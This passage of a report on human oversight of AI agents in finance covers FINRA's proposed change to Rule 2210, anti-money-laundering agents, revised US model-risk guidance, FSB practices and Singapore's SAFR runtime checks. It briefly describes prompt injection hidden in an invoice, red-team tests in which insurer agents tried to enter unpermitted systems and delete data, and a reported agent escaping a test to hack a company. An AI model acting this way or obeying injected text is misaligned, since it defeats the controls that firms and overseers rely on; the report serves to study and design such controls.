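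Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, followed this in January 2026 with a post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which described six types of agent that brokers were starting to explore. They include customer chatbots, agents that write software and agents that watch for market manipulation. One type, the trade execution agent, analyses the market, generates a trading strategy and carries out the trades, with "varying levels of human oversight". The post does not give the number of firms using such agents or describe their oversight. A disclaimer at the end states that the post creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones.

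Neither text requires a person to approve an agent's trade, and FINRA does not name an amount, a type of order or a kind of customer for which approval is necessary. An examiner can still conclude after a loss that the firm's supervision was not reasonably designed. Following every suggestion might help a firm defend itself, but FINRA has not promised that it would.

Some of this vagueness is justified. A requirement to approve every trade would either rule out fast trading agents or produce thousands of meaningless approvals. But many decisions about an agent are slower, such as whether to give it access to the order system, raise its limits or connect it to a new source of data. A named person could approve each of these without delaying any trades. FINRA could require these approvals without choosing a technology or setting a dollar amount for the whole industry.

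In early December 2026, the 2026 edition was still FINRA's latest annual oversight report. The SEC published its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year on 23 October 2026. Its examiners will look at whether firms' use of AI fits their existing supervisory and fiduciary duties, and whether algorithms produce advice consistent with investors' profiles, according to Katten's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). The second question would cover the retired customer's speculative fund. Examination priorities describe what examiners will ask about and do not add new duties.

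### The proposal to end mandatory approval of retail communications

FINRA's Rule 2210 does require advance approval for much of what brokers write to the public. A registered principal, a supervisor with the appropriate qualification, must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on 9 July, proposes to replace this requirement with a risk-based test.

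A retail communication is a written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. A message to 25 or fewer counts as correspondence, which a firm can supervise under its own procedures. The approval requirement has exceptions, including posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services.

These distinctions are hard to apply to AI. A chatbot's written recommendation of a fund to one customer may be correspondence, but if the chatbot sends the same text to 26 customers in a month, a principal should have approved it first. Nobody may have known in advance that so many people would ask. FINRA cites this kind of uncertainty, along with the speed and volume of AI-generated messages, as reasons for the change.

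Under the proposal, each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which kinds of retail communication need approval before use. It would have to consider eight factors:

- how complex the product is, and how familiar the firm is with it
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message
- whether it recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products or services
- whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another company
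- whether it seems tailored to a particular person or audience
- whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons
- how the firm distributes it
- any past problems with the firm's or the employee's communications

A firm that did not review everything in advance would have to train its staff, check afterwards that they followed the procedures, and keep evidence of this. A firm could also choose to keep approving everything in advance. Retail research reports would still need a principal's review before use. Content standards would stay the same, so messages would still have to be fair, balanced and not misleading. The firm would remain responsible for them whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

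FINRA published figures on how often retail communications break the current rules, based on those that firms had to file with it between 2023 and 2025.

| Communications filed | Number | Not fully compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use, all | 4,501 | 24% |
| Before first use, by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Before first use, with certain fund rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |
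| After first use | 172,898 | 10% |

A principal has to approve a communication before the firm files it, so these failure rates are for communications that a person had already approved. Advance approval evidently misses many faults. About 17,000 of the communications filed after first use had at least one, although FINRA counts technical faults as well as misleading content.

Approval may still be useful, because FINRA's 10% is an estimate of p × m in the first section's formula, which depends on both how many drafts had faults and how many of those the principals missed. If 11% of drafts had faults, principals caught almost none of them, but if 40% did, principals caught three quarters, and ending their review could be harmful. The figures are not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. Brokers could help by publishing how often principals reject or correct drafts, and ideally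 how serious the faults were.

The figures support directing more attention to some firms than others. First-year firms accounted for 889 of the roughly 1,080 faulty communications filed before first use. FINRA would keep its own advance review of new firms' widely distributed messages but start the one-year period at a firm's first filing. The year now starts when the firm becomes a member, and many new firms file nothing for months.

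### The arguments over the proposal

Supporters mainly argue that the present rule wastes supervisors' time. The International Council for Derivative Trading, which certifies finance professionals, objects that a routine market commentary gets the same attention as a sales pitch for a complex product. ICFDT (2026) also argues that the rule suited a time when firms produced a countable number of items. Mannello, who has reviewed communications, likewise complains in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that the rule often requires the same level of review for different communications. The brokers' trade association SIFMA (2025) had asked FINRA to modernise Rule 2210 a year earlier, in response to a broader request for comments.

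This is a strong argument if AI has multiplied the number of messages. A principal who spends five minutes on each message can approve about 100 in a working day. If the principal has to approve 1,000, each gets about half a minute, and the approval becomes rubber-stamping. Fully reviewing the 100 riskiest messages would probably protect customers better than glancing at all 1,000, provided the firm can identify the riskiest ones.

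Collins, who generally supports the change, raises this difficulty, asking whether a firm must read every podcast transcript or AI-written message to decide how risky it is, or may rely on a sample. If the firm must read everything to sort it, the proposal saves little time. Collins also asks how FINRA would judge whether a sampling programme was adequate, which the notice does not explain.

Some of the answer is statistical. If a share e of messages is misleading and the firm checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one misleading message is

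1 − (1 − e)^n

If 1% of messages are misleading, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% are misleading, the firm would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The sample a large firm needs barely depends on how many messages it sends, which makes sampling attractive when AI produces them in bulk. Finding one example of a repeated error may lead the firm to all the others. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises misleading messages. Customers may also have acted on other misleading messages by the time the reviewer finds one.

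State regulators have been more sceptical. The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state and provincial regulators, responded to the same broad request as SIFMA. NASAA (2025) argued that changes to FINRA's rules should be narrow and put investor protection first, and warned about AI hallucinations. After Notice 26-14 appeared, a coalition of state regulators urged FINRA to watch brokers' use of AI and social media more closely (Corso, 2026, *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications*). FINRA accepts that the proposal may reduce oversight of some communications, but does not expect a material loss of protection.

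Arroyave strongly backs a risk-based approach but thinks the notice gives firms too little help in governing the AI that does the work. Arroyave also points out that a firm must record messages before it can review them. ICFDT wants firms to record who validated each AI-generated communication and to judge that person's qualifications, not those of "whoever pressed the button". It acknowledges that it sells credentials and could benefit if they counted for more. The record would still be useful, because it would show whether one person had supposedly validated thousands of messages in a day.

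A broker can do without human approval of individual orders because a machine can measure an order's size and block it. No comparable measurement shows whether a paragraph about a fund is fair and balanced. FINRA allows firms to use AI tools to review communications if they vet, test and monitor them. Such tools may catch many faults, but their results are uncertain, unlike a check against a dollar limit. The case for removing advance approval is therefore good for simple, factual messages and much weaker for recommendations. The proposal lists recommendations as a risk factor but would let a firm send them without a principal's prior approval. A safer version would keep approval mandatory for recommendations of complex products and let firms decide about the rest.

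The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, and FINRA does not appear to have taken the proposal further by early December. It would still need the SEC's approval to change the rule. On 15 October, the SEC approved a different amendment to Rule 2210, which lets brokers give projected performance and targeted returns to suitable audiences under certain conditions, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*. That amendment did not remove the need for a principal's approval, so for now a principal must still approve an AI-written retail communication before the broker uses it, unless an existing exception applies.

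## Financial-crime checks in banks, and the model rules that leave agents out

Banks have a legal duty to look for money laundering, which is disguising the proceeds of crime as ordinary income. They cannot identify it with a simple limit like the one a broker's system uses to block orders that are too large. Instead, their monitoring systems flag unusual payments, and investigators review the alerts, most of which turn out to have an innocent explanation. Much of each investigation consists of finding and comparing records, which agents do quickly.

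### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a café normally takes about $20,000 a month in card payments. In one week its account receives $180,000 from six companies and sends nearly all of it abroad. The monitoring system raises an alert, and an agent might investigate it in four steps:

1. It collects the account's history, any earlier alerts, ownership records for the six companies, and the profile that the bank drew up when the café opened the account.
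2. It compares the payments with the profile, which covers the expected turnover, the usual sources of income and any business abroad.
3. It looks for an innocent explanation, such as the owner selling a second property.
4. It either closes the alert with a note of its reasons or drafts a suspicious-activity report, in which a US bank tells the government who was involved, what they did and why it looks wrong.

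As in the accounting tests, omissions in the early steps are hard to see at the end. If the agent never finds the owner's other account at the same bank, its closing note can be accurate in every sentence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The agent also reads documents that the suspect may have written. An invoice from the café could contain hidden instructions to treat the payment as verified, an attack known as prompt injection. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sees this as one of the dangers of agents that can access sensitive information or make transactions.

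A bank can reasonably let an agent collect and compare information alone, since a person can repeat either step later. It is harder to decide what a person must review at the end. An investigator who approves only draft reports checks what leaves the bank but never sees the alerts that the agent wrongly closed, which let laundering continue.

The same problem is more urgent in fraud work, where a bank may hold a suspicious payment until someone has checked it. If an agent releases the hold, the money leaves at once. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists systems that release fraud holds, along with payment agents and instant credit decisions, as uses that examiners may look at more closely.

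### What the law asks about the decision to report

In the United States, Bank Secrecy Act rules require a bank to report a large enough transaction if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, normally within 30 days of first detecting the facts. Each bank must put someone in charge of day-to-day compliance, but the reporting rule does not require a particular person to decide each case.

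The "reason to suspect" standard matters for agents because, if the bank's records would have made a competent investigator suspicious, the bank cannot easily excuse itself by explaining that its software closed the alert.

In October 2025 FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, confirmed with the banking agencies that a bank need not document a decision not to report. This spares investigators a lot of paperwork on innocent customers. But a bank that uses an agent has little reason to skip the record, because the agent can document every closed alert with almost no effort, and nobody can check its work otherwise.

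British law requires a bank's nominated officer to consider each internal report of suspicion and decide whether the bank must pass it on to the authorities. An agent can prepare the file, but the officer must make the decision. However, an agent that closes alerts earlier in the process determines which cases reach the officer. In the European Union, anti-money-laundering rules that apply from July 2027 will require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses AI to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer.

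Customers cannot correct these decisions. A US bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a report, so the customer has nothing to appeal, and a launderer has no reason to complain when the agent closes an alert. The bank or its examiners therefore have to check the agent's work.

### What human review costs and catches

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any actual bank. Suppose an agent closes 2,000 alerts a day, and 3% of them, or 60, should have stayed open. A reviewer spends six minutes on each closed alert and catches 70% of the errors. In the first section's terms, p is 3% and m, the share of errors that the reviewer misses, is 30%. If N is the number of closed alerts and s the share that people review, then

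errors left = N × p × (1 − s × (1 − m))

Reviewing everything (s = 1) leaves 2,000 × 0.03 × 0.3 = 18 errors, and reviewing a random tenth (s = 0.1) leaves about 56. The table also includes a third option, in which the bank identifies and reviews the riskiest tenth, which contains half of the errors.

| What people review | Hours a day | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 60 |
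| A random 10% | 20 | about 4 | about 56 |
| The riskiest 10% | 20 | 21 | 39 |
| Everything | 200 | 42 | 18 |

Full review would occupy 25 people for eight hours a day without a break. Reviewing the random sample would take only a tenth of that time but catch proportionately fewer errors, so reviewers would still work nearly five hours for each error they catch.

A bank with only 20 hours for review could also spend 36 seconds on every alert. This would find more errors than carefully checking a random sample if reviewers caught more than 7% of errors, which seems achievable. But reviewers are unlikely to notice a missing account in 36 seconds, and the bank would not learn how often the agent is wrong.

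Random samples are much better for measuring errors than for removing them. In this example, reviewers would find about 21 wrongly closed alerts in the sample over a five-day week. If a software update doubled the agent's error rate, they would find about 42, and the bank would have good reason to stop the agent and reopen similar cases. A bank therefore needs a random sample to track the agent's error rate and a targeted review to catch errors.

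The 3% figure also makes the agent look better than it is, because most alerts are innocent. Suppose that besides closing 2,000 alerts, 60 of them wrongly, the agent correctly passed 40 suspicious cases to an investigator. It missed 60 of the 100 cases that deserved attention that day. An agent that closed every alert without reading it would have an error rate of only about 5%. A bank should therefore measure the share of suspicious cases its agent misses, for example by giving it old cases in which investigators filed a report and counting how many it closes.

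Targeted review depends on knowing which of the agent's decisions are risky. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a research system at the British bank that examines the inside of an agent's language model and flags when the agent may be about to do something risky. A tool like this could help decide which cases go to a person. It might be less useful when the agent makes a mistake with no sign that anything is wrong, such as closing the café's alert after overlooking an account.

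Human review can cost more than the agent itself. The consulting firm McKinsey found that oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking agent, compared with 20 to 25% for tokens, the units of text that AI developers charge for. On those figures, halving review time would cut these costs by at least 35%, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by at most 12.5%, so a bank that wants to save money will look first at reducing human review.

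The McKinsey figure is limited evidence here because it concerns a customer-service agent, not one that investigates money laundering. It also comes second-hand, from *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, and it does not show how many errors the reviewers caught. Pan suggests collecting evidence on where human intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay, but accepts that some checkpoints may be worth keeping for accountability even if people rarely intervene.

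### What SR 11-7 required, and why agents fit it badly

American banks already had a method for testing software that makes financial judgements. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on model risk management, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. In the guidance, a model is a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into a numerical estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

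SR 11-7 was guidance and not a regulation, but examiners held banks to it. Three of the practices it called for matter most for agents:

- Validation meant testing whether a model's design made sense, whether it worked as intended, and whether its results matched what later happened.
- Effective challenge, a principle that ran through the whole guidance, meant criticism by experts who were independent of the model's developers and had enough influence to get it changed.
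- Monitoring, one element of validation, meant checking that the model still worked as customers, products and markets changed, with a review at least once a year.

These requirements suited a loan model. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default and 3% do, the bank knows something is wrong. The validators can also run the model again on the same data and get the same answer.

An agent that investigates alerts allows no such comparison, because the bank seldom learns whether a customer whose alert it closed was laundering money. The agent may also investigate the same alert differently the second time. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC thinks conventional validation may be insufficient for such systems, which also change often and may rely on another company's model.

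It is also unclear what the bank should validate, since an agent's behaviour can change with its prompts, its tools or a vendor's update to the model. Firms at Bank of England roundtables expected that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents spread, according to a summary quoted in Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop*. The firms wanted to move towards testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

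Banks can still follow the old principles with agents. Someone independent can reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts, and the bank can repeat a set of test cases every time the vendor changes the model. But the schedule of one large validation before use and another review a year later no longer works.

Banks complained about SR 11-7 well before agents arrived. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the guidance led banks to spend heavily on validation cycles, documentation and specialist staff, and examiners applied it more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at small banks. FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"* reports that the institute, which represents large banks, argued that outdated frameworks were delaying AI tools for detecting fraud.

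The guidance's role in anti-money-laundering work was also uncertain. In 2021 the agencies issued a statement on how it applied there and asked banks how they were using it. They acknowledged that not all banks used such models for this purpose or had a formal framework for managing them, according to Banking Exchange's *Regulators reviewing money laundering artificial intelligence rules*.

### The guidance of April 2026

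On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 and withdrew the 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation, effective challenge and monitoring as sound practice, but gives banks more freedom to decide how and how often to do them. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

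The agencies say in a footnote that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and so "not within the scope of this guidance". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. Other AI models, such as those that score payments for fraud, are still covered.

The agencies explained the exclusion only in that footnote. They attributed the wider revision to 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. In *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025), the Consumer Bankers Association had supported applying the principles of the old guidance to AI, but complained that supervisors interpreted them inconsistently.

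The new guidance is also weaker for the models it covers. It sets no enforceable standards, and failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk.

The guidance's boundaries produce odd results in money-laundering work. The agencies also exclude fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a fixed rule raised the alert about the café and an agent closed it, the guidance might cover neither the rule nor the agent. If a statistical model raised it, the guidance would cover the model but not the agent that decided whether anyone saw the result.

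### What still applies to agents

Although the model guidance leaves agents out, a bank that uses them must still report suspicious transactions, treat customers lawfully and avoid unsafe or unsound practices. If it rents an agent from a vendor, the agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships also applies.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC went further, issuing a framework to help its examiners assess "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The OCC was the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The OCC discloses in the framework (2026) that AI helped prepare the text and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

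The central idea is that controls could increase with the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent that can make transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft. This is a more useful dividing line than April's, which depends on the type of technology. An agent that closes alerts may be no more advanced than one that summarises them, but its mistakes matter far more.

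Examiners can sort uses of AI into four risk tiers. Steptoe lists seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the result, and where the system came from. An agent that closes money-laundering alerts without approval would seem to rank high on several of these. But the OCC does not attach fixed controls to each tier, so a high ranking does not automatically require a person's sign-off.

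The OCC also looks at the quality of human review. The National Law Review explains that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop the agent's actions, and that merely clicking a button may not count. In the illustrative bank, an examiner could ask how the reviewers could have had time to check the 2,000 alerts closed each day.

Mayer Brown suggests that a bank could write down what an agent is allowed to do, in terms the bank can test, and treat anything beyond that as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose a bank approves an agent to close alerts on payments below $10,000, and the agent closes one on a payment of $50,000. Even if closing the alert was correct because the customer was innocent, the bank's limit failed to stop the agent.

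None of this binds banks. The OCC tells examiners that the framework creates no new requirements and that the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown notes that most of the suggestions use words such as "may" and "could". Still, a bank that knows what examiners are likely to ask will probably prepare answers.

Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group published its own framework in September 2026. The framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. It helps to cover the many banks that the OCC does not supervise.

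The Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, so a bank can use it as a checklist but an examiner cannot penalise a bank simply for ignoring it. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit backed by financial firms, adapted it from a general framework by NIST, the government's standards agency. It turns broad aims such as accountability into specific controls, and is more demanding for firms that rely heavily on AI than for those only experimenting with it. DefenseStorm (2026), a company that sells security products to banks, recommends it as help banks can use before regulators produce anything formal.

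In October 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were also questioning banks directly about their AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They asked what limits the banks placed on agents, how the banks approved and tracked the agents' actions, whether people took part in key decisions, and how the banks could shut an agent down. The answers are private, so other banks cannot learn from them.

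The agencies planned to follow the April guidance with a public request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said they would issue it "in the near future". It was still planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. The FDIC did publish a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology. That request mentions agents and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments, as FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports, but it does not ask how banks should validate an agent's decisions.

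### Whether the agencies should have left agents out

Critics of the exclusion argue that it removes guidance where banks most need it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about agents by themselves. A large bank with hundreds of validators can probably do that, but a smaller one may have to rely on claims about how well the agent works from the vendor trying to sell it.

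Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Warren is concerned mainly with cyberattacks, but the policies could also obstruct oversight of AI in money-laundering checks. If an examiner finds that nobody rechecks the alerts an agent closes, the examiner has no specific standard to cite and may have to wait until the weakness amounts to an unsafe practice or leads to a missed report.

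Defenders reply that a fixed framework would soon be out of date. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes this case and stresses that existing duties apply in the meantime. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise argues that examiners have tools they can use now. Experience with SR 11-7 supports some caution. If examiners turned an annual review of loan models into a formality, they could do the same with agents, and banks would spend money documenting a version of the agent they no longer used.

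Some regulators seem unsure whether the present arrangement will last. Ten days after the guidance came out, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for assessing whether supervisory guidance was "fit for the future", the ABA Banking Journal reported. In November another Federal Reserve governor, Michael Barr, said that AI developers struggle to make their models well controlled, precise, explainable and replicable, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. The old form of validation assumed that models had roughly these properties.

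The defenders are right that the agencies should not have stretched SR 11-7 to cover agents unchanged. But rapid change is a much stronger reason to avoid rules about how an agent works internally than to avoid rules about what a bank must measure. The agencies could require banks to have independent staff reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts and record what share of suspicious cases the agent missed. This requirement would not become outdated with the next model, and it would cost much less than reviewing every alert. The agencies could start by asking for those figures in their promised request for information, since nobody outside the banks can currently tell whether a typical agent misses 5% of suspicious cases or 60%.

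## When an agent must stop and ask: international guidance and Singapore's runtime checks

American bank regulators left agents out of their guidance on models, but other authorities have begun to describe when an agent should stop and wait for a person. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published practices for financial firms worldwide. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, worked with banks and technology companies to publish a more technical design in which software outside the agent checks each action before it happens. Ho Hern Shin, deputy managing director of MAS, led the FSB's work on AI, according to the FSB (2026).

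### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The Financial Stability Board's June draft guidance has 12 practices, four on running AI across a whole firm and eight on managing each use of it. The tenth covers human oversight. Its most concrete suggestions are to require approval or dual authorisation for payments above a certain value, and to restrict agents' direct access to payment systems so that a person has to carry out the payment.

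A value threshold works only if something checks the amount of each payment and stops any that exceed it. An agent with no access to the payment system cannot pay anyone, even if it ignores the threshold. But having an employee release each payment is slow, so a firm that pays thousands of small invoices will look for software that can safely do it instead.

The draft also recommends giving each agent its own documented identifier. If five agents share a login and one starts making strange requests, the firm cannot tell which one is responsible and has to cut off all five. Each agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and so should any sub-agents it hands parts of the work to.

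Firms should monitor which tools and data an agent uses as well as what it produces. An agent that pays invoices does not need to search customers' records, so such a search may indicate a problem even if every payment is correct. The Board advises assigning this monitoring to staff who did not help design the system, since they have less reason to defend it.

The same staff can study the reviewers. The draft tells firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything, and also those whose overrides suggest that the agent's goals have drifted from the firm's. Frequent overrides may mean that reviewers are correctly stopping an agent that is performing badly.

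Firms should try to make an agent break its limits before a criminal does. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that when a large life insurer did this, testers could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. One company's test does not show how often such attacks succeed, but it is a good reason to enforce limits outside the agent.

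### What changed between June and October

The June draft mentioned actions that might need a person's approval, including high-risk ones and steps outside the agent's original task. Under the final text of 15 October, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Channel NewsAsia reported that the text also describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses.

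An approval trigger is a condition that the firm sets in advance, such as an amount, a new payee or an action that is hard to undo. The firm sets it in advance because it cannot rely on an agent to notice its own mistakes. The accounting agent that overlooked $23,500 of fees was confident in its answer, so an instruction to ask when unsure would not have helped. The draft lists a low confidence score as one possible reason for a person to step in, which may catch some errors but not those the agent makes confidently.

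The Board lets each firm set the amounts. This is reasonable, since $50,000 is a routine payment for a large bank and a serious loss for a small broker. But a firm could set its trigger so high, at $10 million for example, that its agent would rarely have to ask a person, and the firm could still say it had a trigger.

The Board also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", although some personnel controls suit them. For example, a firm gives a new clerk an individual login and a spending limit, and cancels both when the clerk leaves. Other controls depend on the clerk being a person. A clerk who receives an odd request from a director may feel uneasy and ask a colleague, and knows that fraud can end in dismissal or prison. A clerk's misunderstanding is also limited to that clerk, whereas a firm may run 50 copies of an agent that all misread the same instruction.

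The Board's reason was that agents do not reason like humans. Cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, take a similar view. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes their warning that controls designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents. Their example is an agent that finds a technical loophole in its instructions. Dropping the label was sensible, provided firms keep the logins and spending limits.

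The Board said it had strengthened its advice on agents because of comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. Several incidents over the summer had also worried policymakers. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Channel NewsAsia reported.

### What the industry said, and how much force the guidance has

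In comments sent on 21 July, the Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, asked that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). A case study shows what worked at one firm, but an examiner could easily start asking every other firm why it does not do the same.

JPMorganChase told the Board that it was already adapting its controls to agents. These include runtime limits, thresholds beyond which riskier actions go to someone else, circuit breakers that halt the system, and a named accountable person. The bank considers these controls broadly in line with the draft. Large banks therefore seem to object less to the controls than to not being able to choose which ones they use.

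Some individuals wanted the Board to be more specific. Stephen T asked for "tested deactivation", which would require a firm to show that it can switch off an important agent, because an untested kill switch may not work. Ramasamy S proposed "action authority envelopes", which are software-enforced limits on what an agent may do alone. A person would have to approve anything beyond those limits, so the envelope would specify which actions require human oversight.

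The practices are voluntary, and firms that follow them must still comply with local law. The Board describes them as a menu, not an international standard, although the draft "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them. Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own controls with them. Examiners can now also base their questions about agents on a list that an international body has endorsed.

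### Singapore's SAFR framework

On 3 July 2026 MAS published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper on how to enforce the triggers that make an agent stop and ask. "Runtime" means while a program is running, as opposed to while it is being designed or tested. MAS wrote the paper with financial institutions and financial-technology companies under BuildFin.ai, its programme for developing AI in finance, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026).

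According to FinTech Global's *MAS moves to rein in autonomous AI agents in finance*, the paper starts from the problem that agents work too fast for hands-on human oversight. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes the result as a move away from static oversight of models. A runtime check determines whether a particular payment may go ahead. This is much easier than using model validation to judge whether an agent generally works well, because the amount, the payee and the limit are all known.

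SAFR has four parts:

- Agent identity establishes which agent is acting, so that the system can apply the right limits to it.
- The controls repository holds the rules. They come from the firm's policies, regulation, the terms of a financial product, and mandates that users have given.
- The disposition engine compares each proposed action with the relevant rules and decides what happens to it.
- The audit log keeps a record of each decision, including the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome.

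Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* lists four outcomes the engine can reach: auto-execute, where the action goes ahead; deny, where the engine rejects it; escalate, where a person decides; and observe, where the action goes ahead with a flag for monitoring.

Flagging, the last outcome, is useful when staff can still reverse the action, such as a transfer between two of the firm's own accounts that they can undo the next morning. If the action is an instant payment to an outsider, the flag may only help the firm learn how it lost the money.

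The log is append-only, so the system can add entries but not change old ones, and it is tamper-evident. A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to include in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain of codes after it. This protects the record from later changes but doesn't ensure that an entry was true when it was made. The log might also accurately record that a manager clicked "approve" without showing whether the manager read anything. Devin, another respondent to the Board's draft, asked for evidence, at the point of decision, of why relying on the AI was justified. For a payment, that could mean storing the invoice and contract the approver opened.

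SAFR is not law, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is not regulatory guidance, a statement of what supervisors expect, or a prediction of future rules. The AI risk management guidelines that MAS proposed in November 2025 are closer to regulation. The proposal covered AI agents and asked all financial institutions to keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much each one matters, and apply controls such as human oversight and testing throughout each system's use. Breaching a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when judging how risky a firm is. Firms in any sector can also use the governance framework for agents that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026.

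As of early December 2026, neither MAS nor its partners appear to have published results from pilots of SAFR, so the case for SAFR rests on its design. The most useful figures would be how many actions agents proposed, how many the engine sent to people, and how many of those the people were right to stop.

### One payment, check by check

The limits in this example are invented. The treasury department of an insurer in Singapore, which manages the company's cash, uses an agent to pay suppliers. The agent reads an invoice from a new software supplier and proposes a payment of $48,000. The disposition engine then runs six checks on the proposal.

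| Check | Rule | What the engine finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Only the treasury agent may propose supplier payments | The credentials match | Continue |
| Maximum | Reject anything above $100,000 | $48,000 | Continue |
| Sanctions | Reject any payee on a sanctions list | No match | Continue |
| Daily total | Ask a person above $150,000 | $60,000 paid today, so $108,000 with this payment | Continue |
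| Amount | Ask a person above $25,000 | $48,000 | Ask a person |
| Payee | Ask a person about any new payee or account | New payee | Ask a person |

The engine applies the strictest result, so it holds the payment and sends a request to the treasury manager. If any check had rejected the payment, the manager could not have approved it.

Different payments would lead to the other outcomes. The engine would carry out a $6,000 payment to an existing supplier at once. An $18,000 payment to an existing supplier would go ahead with a flag if the insurer flags such payments between $10,000 and $25,000. The engine would reject a $120,000 payment.

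The engine has checked that the payment is within the rules, but it cannot detect a forged invoice, so the manager has to check for that. The manager finds the contract, confirms that the company ordered the software, and phones the supplier to check the account number. The phone number should come from the contract, because a forger would put a false one on the invoice.

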